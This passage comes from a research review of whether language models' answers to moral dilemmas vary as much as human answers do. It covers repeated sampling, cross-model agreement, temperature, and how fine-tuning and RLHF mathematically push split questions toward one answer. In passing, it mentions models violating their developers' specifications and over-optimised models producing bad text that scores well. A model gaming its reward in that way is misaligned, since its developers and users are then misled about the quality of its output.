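Models could be just as uniform when they chose to flip a coin. When its earlier answers were left out of the conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin every time on two pairs that differed only in drinking. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each did so on one such pair. A model can therefore be undecided about a question and still give the same answer every time.

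Training on human choices changed this. Dickerson and colleagues took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, fine-tuned four smaller open models on 30 of each person's decisions (3,960 in all), and tested how often the models predicted the other ten. Accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77% with two options, and from 41–46% to 56–66% with the coin as a third option. None of the four models chose the coin before the training, but they often did afterwards.

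The researchers consider the models' indecision poorly calibrated because over 60% of the coin flips fell on decisions where the person had chosen a patient, but a well-calibrated model could produce a figure that high. If 20% of people flip a coin on some pair of patients, and a model does so in 20% of its runs, the model matches the human rate of indecision exactly. Yet if each run is matched with a random person, 80% of the model's coin flips will still fall on someone who chose a patient. Judging calibration would require comparing the human and model rates of indecision for each pair.

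### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

The Moral Dilemma Dataset, which Russo and colleagues published at EACL in March 2026, covers far more problems than the kidney questions, which examine one in great detail. They began with 22,451 Reddit posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one without the forum's typical language. Then they asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each rewrite still looked like a forum post, and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognized. They did this to stop models from repeating verdicts they had seen in training.

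The rewriting also reduced flattery. On the original posts, models matched the commenters much less well when over 90% condemned the poster than when over 90% sided with the poster. On the rewritten posts, they matched about equally well in both cases. But the human verdicts were on the original posts, so some of the measured gap may come from the rewriting. In a check with 100 participants, people who read the rewrites gave the same answers about the plot as those who read the originals 86% to 92% of the time.

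The final 1,618 dilemmas have about 32 human verdicts each. Russo and colleagues tested ten models, the newest of which was OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025. They asked each model for a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable, followed by a reason, and repeated each dilemma as many times as it had human verdicts. For each dilemma, they took the difference between the share of people and the share of the model's runs that answered "acceptable". The average gap was 0.23 to 0.25 for the OpenAI models, 0.29 to 0.33 for the Claude models, and up to 0.34 for the others.

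These averages are hard to interpret on their own, because a model that always gave the majority's verdict and one that chose by flipping a fair coin would both have an average gap of about 0.25. The dilemmas are divided almost equally among five levels of human consensus, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. The first model's average gap would be about 0.05 at the highest level and 0.45 at the lowest, and the second model's would be the reverse.

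The results are more useful when broken down by level of consensus. The gap between models and commenters was small where over 90% of commenters agreed, so the models weren't answering at random. Near an even split, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models. If commenters were divided exactly 50/50, a gap of that size would mean a model's answers split 84/16. Many dilemmas got the same verdict in nearly every run, while others got a mixture. The models' answers varied considerably more than text-davinci-003's did on the footbridge dilemma, but much less than the commenters' did.

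In a July 2025 preprint, Russo and colleagues add that the dominant verdict on these divided dilemmas was usually "acceptable". According to the preprint, 63% of comments excused the poster, but according to the conference paper, 63% condemned the poster. This discrepancy makes it hard to say whether the models are more lenient than people.

To add variety, Russo and colleagues gave each run a persona, based first on the age and gender that users had stated, and then on scores for age, gender and politics inferred from the forums each commenter used. The average gaps were 0.29 and 0.27, no better than those of the OpenAI models without personas. A "model council", which spread the runs across ten models, had the smallest average gap, 0.22. But its gap was still about 0.3 on the most divided dilemmas, so mixing models recovered only a little of the human disagreement.

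### The reasons behind the verdicts

People who agree on a verdict may have different reasons for it. To compare the reasons, Russo and colleagues used Value Kaleidoscope, a language model that names the values a text appeals to. It produced 3,783 different expressions, many nearly the same, such as "the emotional well-being of Michael" and "the emotional well-being of your brother". The researchers grouped similar expressions by computer, had GPT-4o-mini label the groups, and asked five people to correct the result. Four of the five arrived at the same list of 60 values.

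The ten most common values in the models' reasons made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common in people's reasons. The other 50 values made up the rest in each case. Nine of the ten are the same on both lists, including autonomy, care, respect and honesty, but the models relied on the common values much more than people did. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

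People and models differ less within each dilemma. Russo and colleagues calculated the entropy of the values mentioned for each dilemma, scaled from 0 to 1, and it averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. Much of the narrowness therefore seems to come from models repeating the same values across dilemmas, while people bring up different values for different problems. Style may also contribute, since a commenter who writes "family comes first" and a model that writes about balancing autonomy and care give the labeling program very different text, even if their reasoning is similar.

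### Prompting with human values

Russo and colleagues then used these values to make the models' answers more varied. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives the model a different set of moral priorities on each run. It starts from $G_0$, the frequency of each of the 60 values in all the human reasons. Each topic $t$ then gets its own frequencies $G_t$, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one:

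$$G_t \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0)$$

The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more the topic's frequencies can differ from the overall ones. For each run, the program draws a few values from $G_t$, gives them weights, and tells the model to judge the dilemma entirely by those weights. This profile of weighted values doesn't contain the human verdict, so a model could still give its usual verdict with a different justification.

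The average gap fell from 22 percentage points with the council to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of the models' mentions, down from 81.6%. Coin flips would have done very well on the divided dilemmas and badly on the rest, so simple randomness can't explain such large improvements in both the average and the divided dilemmas.

The exact figures are probably too favorable. With 32 answers per dilemma, a model whose probability exactly matched an even human split would still miss it by about 7 points on average through chance, so a gap of 5 points is smaller than independent draws should produce. The average of 8 points also depends on the choice of $\alpha$. It was 18.2 points at $\alpha = 1$, 13.7 at 5, 8.0 at 10 and 11.6 at 20, and Russo and colleagues reported the best setting. A more believable result comes from 300 further dilemmas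 that they hadn't used to build the list of values, where the gap still fell substantially, from 24 points to 11.

Most users see only one answer, so they don't benefit from variety between runs. To address this, Russo and colleagues combined several profiles into a single reply that set out different perspectives. One hundred participants each compared five such replies with ordinary ones. They rated the combined replies as more pluralistic (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) but preferred them in only 258 of 500 comparisons (51.6%), which could easily happen by chance.

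### Raising the temperature

Russo and colleagues ran all ten models at temperatures 0 and 1. Every model was closer to people at 1, with the average gap shrinking by between 0.03 (Qwen 1.5 72B) and 0.12 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but a gap remained. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 only reveals variation already present in the models' probabilities, so the gap at temperature 1 still needs an explanation.

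Raising the temperature $T$ above 1 adds variation that isn't in the model's own probabilities, but softmax limits how well this can match human answers. If the model's preferred answer leads the other by $d$ logits, dividing by $T$ changes that lead to $d/T$. A human split corresponds to a lead of $h$, the logarithm of the ratio of the majority share to the minority share. A single temperature can match people on every question only if $d/h$ equals $T$ for all of them.

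Raising the temperature would not make the model match people on both trolley questions in the study by Park and colleagues. On the footbridge question, the log-odds of answering "impermissible" were at least 5.8 for the model and 1.6 for people, so matching the human split would take a temperature of at least 3.7. On the lever question, the model answered "impermissible" 64% of the time, while about four-fifths of people in earlier research approved of pulling the lever. No temperature can reverse the model's majority, and at 3.7 it would still answer "impermissible" about 54% of the time.

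A researcher can avoid the gibberish that high temperatures produce by rescaling only the probabilities of the answer letters. The mismatch between questions would remain, and raising the temperature would push answers towards 50/50 even on questions where people agree. On the Moral Dilemma Dataset, an extremely high temperature would give the same average gap as the fair coin, 0.25. GPT-4o-mini already has that average gap at temperature 1.

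Some intermediate temperature might reduce the gap for a particular model if the model favors its top answer less strongly on questions that divide people. Russo and colleagues tested no temperature above 1. Dickerson and colleagues tried temperatures 0 and 2 with ten runs per model, and the preferred patient mostly stayed the same. In most models it changed on two pairs, one where the second patient had one more drink per day and one where the second patient had one more dependent. Temperature can't change which answer has the highest score for a given prompt, so these changes must have come from chance in such small samples or from different earlier answers in the conversation, neither of which would indicate human-like disagreement.

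### Studies that report a match

Some researchers have concluded that language models behave much like human participants at ordinary temperatures. Park and colleagues cite Horton (2023), who found GPT-3's behavior in economic experiments qualitatively similar to people's. Whether this conflicts with the findings on repeated sampling depends on what the researchers compared, because a model can reproduce the direction of an effect without any of the variation in human answers. On the trolley questions, text-davinci-003 approved of pulling the lever more often than of pushing, as people do, but it never approved of pushing.

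In other studies, researchers create variation by changing the prompt. Argyle and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 descriptions of people with different backgrounds and compared the results with human voting patterns and word associations. The pooled answers can vary even if every simulated Republican gives the same answer. Santurkar and colleagues therefore compared models with the full range of opinion inside each group. They point out that a model can look strongly liberal when judged by its most common answer and still fail to capture how liberals differ from one another.

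Other reports of a match between models and people, such as the high correlations that Dillion and colleagues found, are based on averages across many questions, which don't measure disagreement within a single question.

A model's answers to a question can vary as much as people's and still be distributed differently. On the lever question, text-davinci-003 approved in 36% of its answers and disapproved in 64%, a variance of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for a population in which four-fifths approve. The model was more diverse than people by that measure, but 44 of every 100 answers would have had to change to match the human distribution.

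## Different models asked the same moral question

A pool of models can be diverse even if each model in it gives nearly the same answer every time. Suppose ten models each split 98/2 on a yes-or-no dilemma. If six favor Yes and four favor No, their pooled answers split about 60/40. If all ten favor Yes, the pooled answers split 98/2, just like those of any single model. The pool's diversity therefore depends on whether models from different companies lean the same way on questions that divide people.

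### Advice from 25 models

Taubenfeld and colleagues, of Google Research and two universities, tested this most directly. They used Google's Gemini 3 to turn 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 scenarios, each a short request for advice. Each scenario received ten human answers, from a pool of 550 people who lived mostly in the United States and Britain. The abstract gives the number of scenarios as 23,000, but that is roughly the total number of human answers.

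The researchers put each scenario 20 times to 25 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They told the models to reply in at most two sentences and recommend exactly one of the two actions. In early trials without this instruction, most models often replied that both options were possible. The results therefore describe the advice users get when they insist on a clear answer; otherwise, they may well hear both sides.

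On scenarios that split the annotators evenly, agreement within a model averaged more than 91%. Agreement across ten models, measured with one reply from each, was above 83% on the same scenarios. Ten coin flips would have given about 62%.

These percentages are easier to judge as the chance that two answers disagree. If ten models split 8.3 to 1.7 on average, two randomly chosen models give opposite advice in 19% to 31% of scenarios, depending on how much the split varies between scenarios. By the same calculation, two runs of a single model differ 9% to 17% of the time, and two people differ close to half the time. Asking another company's assistant therefore roughly doubles a user's chance of getting the opposite advice, compared with asking the same assistant again. Asking another person would raise it much further.

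The way the scenarios were written may inflate the agreement between models. The researchers told Gemini 3 to make one action preferable in some scenarios and to leave others balanced. If models picked up a hint about the preferable action that people missed, they would agree on a scenario that looked evenly divided. Analyzing only the scenarios meant to be balanced would test this. Such hints can't be the whole explanation, though, because the council of ten models also recovered little of the human disagreement on dilemmas that Reddit users had lived through.

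Models from different companies also depart from human consensus in similar ways. When at least eight of ten annotators agreed, even some of the strongest models favored the opposite action in 15% to 20% of cases. In one case, nine of ten annotators would tell a manager who fears layoffs to hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. Taubenfeld and colleagues found this preference for expressing emotion across models, so combining their answers wouldn't cancel it out.

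### Value totals over 3,000 dilemmas

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, report even closer agreement, but their measure can't detect disagreement on individual dilemmas. Their dataset, VALACT-15K, starts from 3,000 Reddit posts about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The researchers sorted these 20 actions into five questions with four options each, for 15,000 questions in total.

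Five American and five Chinese models answered the questions at the lowest possible temperature. Grok 4 was slow and expensive, so it answered only a tenth of them. The researchers calculated how often each model chose each of ten values. These frequencies correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 Americans who each answered about 110 questions, the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

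Two models can have identical totals without ever giving the same answer. One model might choose security on the first 1,500 dilemmas and benevolence on the rest, while another does the reverse. A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose two models both choose among the four options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, depending on the values the options express, and suppose their choices are otherwise unrelated. Over 15,000 questions their totals would be almost identical, but they would choose the same option only 30% of the time:

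$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30$$

The human results show the same effect. The 47 participants differed a great deal from one another, but their averaged totals correlated with the models' at 0.99.

The comparison is also unequal because people answered far fewer questions. With about 107 answers, chance typically moves the share of each value by almost 3 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 points for 15,000 answers. The results of two people with exactly the same priorities would therefore not correlate at 1. Participants also repeated their answer only 69.4% of the time when a question came up again with its options in a different order. Noise alone is unlikely to produce a correlation as low as −0.79, so the participants must have had different priorities, but the contrast with the models is smaller than it appears in the raw figures. A fairer comparison would give each model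 110 questions and count how often two models choose the same option.

### The same verdicts for the same reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, did compare individual answers. They selected 500 short cases from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral questions, and collected verdicts from three annotators per case and from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

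$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the share of pairs of answers that match, and $P_e$ is the share that would match by chance, which was slightly more than half. Two annotators gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time and two models did so 91.2% of the time, so kappa was 0.755 for the annotators and 0.815 for the models. The difference is small, but the annotators agreed on most of these cases, which left the models little room to agree more.

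The difference is larger in the reasons behind the verdicts. For some cases, annotators and models selected the moral principles at stake from a list of ten, including harm, honesty and promise-keeping. The researchers measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. For other questions about reasons, respondents picked a single option, and the researchers counted matches.

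| Reason | Two people | Two of the three models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles that a wrong act violates (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles at stake in an excuse (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of an excuse (matches) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why an expectation is or isn't fair (matches) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

In the first two rows, a person's reasons overlap with a model's almost as much as with another person's. So the models give reasons that people also give, but they tend to choose the same ones as each other. In one case, someone refuses to pay cash at a toll booth "because I stole this car". All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong.

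The annotators came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background. A wider sample would probably have disagreed more with one another, which would have increased the difference from the models.

### Cases that divide the models

Models disagree on some moral questions. For *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) wrote 100 scenarios and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model answered each scenario three times in an instant mode, with little or no reasoning before the answer, and three times in a thinking mode. In instant mode, all five models reached the same majority verdict on 79 scenarios. The 21 on which they differed included versions of the footbridge dilemma, harmless acts that break a taboo, and torture to find a ticking bomb.

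Madur describes agreement on these 21 scenarios as close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08. Alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. But alpha was bound to be low because he selected only scenarios on which the five models disagreed. When five models disagree on a yes-or-no question, they must split 4–1 or 3–2, so at least four of the ten possible pairs disagree, and alpha can't rise much above 0.2. On average, 5.4 pairs agreed, which means that four of the five models gave the same answer on about 15 of the 21 scenarios.

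The models agreed somewhat more in thinking mode. The average number of agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7, and alpha rose to 0.23, though the 95% confidence interval for the increase in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36. Four previously unanimous scenarios each gained a dissenter. Each verdict rests on only three runs, so some of the original dissents may have been due to chance and would also have disappeared if the models had answered again without thinking. The average amount of thinking ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

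The experiment had no human sample, so it can't show whether people would have been more divided than the models. Madur also warns that textbooks and websites discuss many of the classic scenarios, so the models may have agreed on the easy ones by repeating a standard answer. That explanation doesn't work as well for the advice scenarios in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, which were new and had no standard answer.

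### What counts as reasonable

The law often requires people to behave "reasonably" without exactly defining the term. For *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) wrote or borrowed 25 questions about reasonable quantities, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take. About half of their 500 participants gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave an ideal amount. The researchers also put each question 20 times to 26 models from six companies and pooled the answers.

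The spread of the models' answers differed significantly from the spread of people's on 20 of the 25 questions. The researchers measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of a group's answers from its middle answer. They list this figure for 22 questions, and the models' was smaller than people's on 13, equal on four and larger on five. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs, most models answered 24 hours. The researchers suggest that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

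One of the five exceptions depends on the measure of spread. When asked how many days the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, the models had a median absolute deviation of 60 days, compared with 8 for people. But the models' median answer was 90 days, compared with 10 for people, so their spread relative to the median was smaller (67% versus 80%). The researchers also removed extreme answers from both groups, which probably hid more variation among people than among models.

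The typical answers from the pool of 26 models also differed from people's on other questions. The models' median answer for the time allowed before a criminal trial was 12 weeks, while people's was 6. For the share of profits car manufacturers would spend on extra safety features, the median was 5% for models and 15% for people. Adding more models to such a pool would make a shared bias easier to measure but wouldn't remove it.

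### Studies in which models differ

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) found differences between models that seem to contradict the agreement described so far. In August and September 2024, they gave 30 everyday tasks to 100 Americans and ran each task 100 times on six models, the oldest of which were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. At least some models differed significantly from one another on 27 of the 30 tasks, and every model differed from every other on seven.

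| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 11% more to buy fruit at a farmers' market | 76% | Claude 100%, the other five at most 5% |
| Pay 20% more at a shop that doesn't sell user data | 70% | All six 100% |
| Choose the most eco-friendly flight | 28% | About 50% for two models, 0–17% for four |
| Average restaurant tip | 19.1% | 9.0–18.9% |

When the researchers reordered the options in two tasks, all six models changed their choices substantially, so some differences between models may come from a tendency to pick options in certain positions on the list. No order produced results from the models that resembled people's.

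In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate, from 0 to 4, how wrong the act was in each of 116 short scenes. Models from the same company tended to have similar patterns of ratings, and OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty. Across companies, models generally rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than a representative American sample did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely.

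Kirgis mapped the models using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, even if the variation is small. The map shows that the companies' models have different patterns. Because it represents people by a single average, it does not show whether the models differ from one another more or less than individual people do.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a larger experiment that compared twelve leading models on over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. It also found that model families from different companies systematically prioritized different values.

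### How models can both agree and differ

The farmers' market task shows how both findings can be true. Claude always chose the market, and the other five models almost never did. Yet when all six models' answers are pooled, the chain store gets between 79% and 83% of them. That is close to the cross-model agreement that Taubenfeld and colleagues found, and they would have counted it as strong agreement. The pooled answers aren't much less divided than those of the human sample, but most people in that sample chose the market.

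The counts of significant differences and the agreement percentages measure different things. A significance test checks whether two models differ at all. With 100 runs each, a model that never chooses an option and one that chooses it 10 times differ significantly, even after a strict correction for all 21 pairings of the six models and the human group. Those two models would still give the same answer 90% of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead ask whether models vary as much as people do, and models can differ reliably from one another while varying much less than people.

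Rating scales also show differences that yes-or-no verdicts miss. If one company's models rate an act 2.6 out of 4 and another's rate it 3.4, both would call the act wrong if asked yes or no.

A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose that on some dilemma, models lean toward one action by $\mu$ on average, measured in log-odds, and that individual models vary around this average in a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$. Ignoring variation between runs, the share of models that favor the common action is

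$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. When the shared lean is exactly as large as the standard deviation, 84% of models favor the same action. Cross-model agreement of 83% is therefore compatible with differences between models that are about as large as the lean they share. A researcher who measures how strongly each model favors an action would find large differences, while one who counts recommendations would find that most models agree.

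The age of the models may also matter. Arunasalam and colleagues collected their main data in 2024, while most of the evidence for close agreement comes from models released later. The tasks also differed, so the studies can't show whether models have become more alike. Running the 30 tasks again on current models would test this directly.

### Similar texts and similar verdicts

Models resemble one another outside moral questions too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and reports that models repeat themselves and that different models produce similar texts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined three of its main results and found the evidence weaker than it had appeared. The original paper says the answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters,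 but several kinds of analysis contradicted this.

The original paper also compares answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two texts about time will usually be more similar to each other than to a text about something else, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains after they account for this. They don't claim to have settled whether the effect is real.

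This criticism is weaker against studies of moral verdicts that include human answers. When people and models choose between the same two actions, the human answers show how much agreement the question produces. On a scenario that splits annotators evenly, the question alone can't explain why over 83% of models choose the same action.

### Why companies' models lean the same way

Patel and colleagues list several explanations from other researchers' work but don't test them. One is that companies train their models on overlapping collections of web text, many of them derived from the public archive Common Crawl. If the texts about a dilemma favor one action 60/40, base models trained on them may all lean slightly toward that action. Suppose each company's post-training then strengthens that lean to 98/2. Two models would now agree 96% of the time, even if the companies' methods had nothing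 else in common. Shared text could explain why models lean in the same direction, but it can't explain on its own why each model's answers are so uniform.

Models from different companies might also agree because they were trained on other companies' models' output. Developers sometimes use answers from an existing model as examples in supervised fine-tuning, and newer web text includes more writing by chatbots. If this were the main cause, models that share an origin should agree most, but the results of Machidon and colleagues don't fit that prediction well. The researchers also tested four smaller models, two from Google's Gemma family and two that Slovenian developers had built on Gemma. The overlap between these models' principles for wrong acts was 0.566, compared with 0.687 for the three models from competing companies. Smaller models make more mistakes, which could hide similarities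 that come from a shared origin. But the result also suggests that models become more alike as they get better at picking out the same features of a case.

The third explanation is similar post-training. Companies want assistants that are helpful and avoid harm, so they may reward similar answers. The shared preference for expressing emotion fits this explanation, because it goes against what most annotators recommended. So does another result from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. Models violated their specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave, 5 to 13 times as often on the scenarios where they disagreed most. The researchers attribute this partly to contradictions and vague wording in the documents. Models may therefore agree more where their developers' instructions are clear, although the correlation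 doesn't prove it.

Post-training probably also creates differences between companies' models. Kirgis considers it a plausible reason that models from the same company resemble one another, but says he can't tell from his data which stage of training is responsible. Goals that companies share could give their models similar moral leanings, while each company's choice of raters, examples and rules could make its models differ from the others.

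Comparing base models from several companies on the same dilemmas would help separate these explanations. If the base models already lean the same way, shared training text is the more likely cause. If they agree only after post-training, the cause is more likely to be similar example answers and rewards. To test the influence of other models' output, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model on answers from different assistants and check whether each copy adopts the verdicts of its assistant.

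## How post-training can remove minority answers

Post-training can turn a base model's 60/40 split between two answers to a dilemma into 98/2, even if nobody at the company training the model has a view on the dilemma. The usual methods make the answer judged better for each prompt more likely, and they make an answer that 40% of people would give less likely, much as they would a mistake.

### Training on one right answer

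In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the example answer. If that answer is Yes, the loss is 0.51 when the model gives Yes a probability of 60%, 0.11 at 90%, and 0.01 at 99%. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a model free to choose any probabilities would therefore minimize the loss by giving the example answer a probability of 100%.

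Each training step raises the score of Yes relative to No in proportion to No's remaining probability. These increases shrink as No becomes less likely, but they never reverse. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, so No usually keeps a little probability.

The narrowing comes from training on a single answer per prompt, not from supervised fine-tuning itself. If a prompt comes with 60 Yes answers and 40 No answers, the average loss is lowest when the model gives Yes a probability of exactly 60%. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, using four small assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families and people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured the probability that two answers to the same question match, and divided the model's probability by the human one. For a model that splits 98/2 and people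 who split 60/40, this ratio is 1.85. Three of the four assistants started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on enough survey answers, all four had ratios close to 1 on all three surveys.

If many writers each answered different prompts according to their own conscience, a model could learn the range of their views, because nothing in a new prompt would reveal which writer's view to predict. Developers who want a helpful assistant rarely collect answers this way. When writers follow the same guidelines, their answers lose that range before training begins.

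### Rewarding the preferred answer

RLHF works with scores instead of example answers. Let $\pi(y)$ be the model's probability of answer $y$ to some prompt, $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ the probability before this training, and $r(y)$ the reward model's score. Training looks for the probabilities that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

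The first term is the average reward. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model hasn't moved from its starting point and grows as it moves away. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model optimized too strongly for its scores can produce bad text that scores well. The starting point is often a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so some of the narrowing may have happened before this stage.

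Here $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and more pressure to raise the reward. Many papers instead use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, which is $1/\beta$ here. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) follows that convention, so its setting of 0.1 corresponds to $\beta = 10$ in the formula above.

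At the best set of probabilities, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires $r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$ to be the same for every answer, which gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{base}}(y')\,e^{\beta r(y')}}$$

After training, the probability of an answer $y$ is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is its score. With two answers, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e^{\beta \Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the scores. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

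Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the preferences as evidence. He also shows that RLHF is a special case of matching a target distribution. The formula above defines that target, rather than the share of people who hold each view, which is a problem for minority answers.

### A 60/40 split worked through

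To train the reward model, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It says that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

If 60% of annotators prefer Yes, the best-fitting scores for Yes and No differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. Suppose the base model also splits 60/40, so its odds for Yes are 1.5. Training multiplies these odds by $e^{0.405\beta} = 1.5^\beta$ to give $1.5^{1+\beta}$. Yes then gets 69% at $\beta = 1$, where the odds are 2.25, and 98.9% at $\beta = 10$, where they are about 86.

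The same calculation works for other splits, again with the base model and the annotators divided in the same way:

| $\beta$ | Majority of 51% | Majority of 60% | Majority of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 51.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 69.2% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 77.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 60.8% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 98.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the two splits are the same, training has the same effect on the answer as sampling the base model at temperature $1/(1+\beta)$, which is about 0.09 at $\beta = 10$. A user sampling at temperature 1 sees no sign that training has already sharpened the probabilities this much.

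The footbridge dilemma illustrates how little pressure can produce an extreme result. People in Many Labs 2 split 83/17 against pushing, while text-davinci-003 called pushing permissible in none of 1,030 runs. If its base model and its annotators had both split 83/17, a $\beta$ of about 2.7 would have reduced the minority answer to below 0.3%. The real splits could have been quite different.

If the base model and most annotators favor different answers, the outcome depends on $\beta$. For example, if the base model answers Yes 40% of the time and 60% of annotators prefer Yes, the two cancel out at $\beta = 1$, and the trained model answers Yes 50% of the time. At $\beta = 10$, it answers Yes 97.5% of the time, so strong training can reverse the base model's preference as well as remove the minority answer.

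### What the calculation assumes

The reward model learns from all annotators' choices pooled together, with no record of who chose what. It gives each answer a single score, so the gap between the scores for Yes and No is the same whether 60% of annotators always choose Yes or every annotator chooses Yes 60% of the time.

When there are more than two answers, pooling can favor one that few annotators rank first. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer "pushing is right", 40% prefer "pushing is wrong", and 20% prefer "it depends". Everyone in the first two groups ranks "it depends" second, and the last group is evenly divided about the other two. Then 60% of annotators prefer "it depends" to "pushing is right", and 60% prefer it to "pushing is wrong". If the base model starts with equal probabilities, the trained model gives "it depends" a probability of 97% at $\beta = 10$. This may be part of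 why most models in the early trials by Taubenfeld and colleagues often replied that both options were possible. Skobelev and colleagues cite a more general result by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), that pooling preferences from annotators who use different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns points for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

The calculation also assumes that the reward model fits the preferences perfectly and that training reaches the exact optimum. Neither is true in practice. Stopping training early leaves the model closer to where it started, and Xiao and colleagues believe, based on public information, that OpenAI has done this. They point out that early stopping can reduce the distortion but not eliminate it, because training still moves the model toward the same optimum.

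This analysis also makes the simplifying assumption that all Yes answers earn the same reward. Real answers are whole texts, and some read better than others. Dierking and colleagues show that if every text on one side scores at least $\Delta$ higher than every text on the other, the odds of the higher-scoring side still grow by a factor of at least $e^{\beta\Delta}$. But scores for the two sides will often overlap. As $\beta$ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring text, so a minority view can disappear just because the best-written answer defended the other side.

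### Why more preference data does not cure this

More comparisons do fix one problem, sampling error. If people are evenly divided, the base model splits 60/40 for Yes, and developers have 100 comparisons, 55 of them might favor Yes by chance. At $\beta = 10$, that would raise Yes from 60% to 92%. If 55 favored No instead, Yes would fall to 17%. With unlimited comparisons, the gap between the scores would shrink to zero and the model would keep its original 60/40 split.

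But if people are divided 60/40, even unlimited comparisons would only confirm the gap of 0.405, which the formula still turns into 98.9%. Xiao and colleagues prove that the distortion remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. A larger or more representative group of annotators would help identify the majority answer correctly, but the minority answer would still almost vanish at the same $\beta$.

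### Whether the reward or the penalty is to blame

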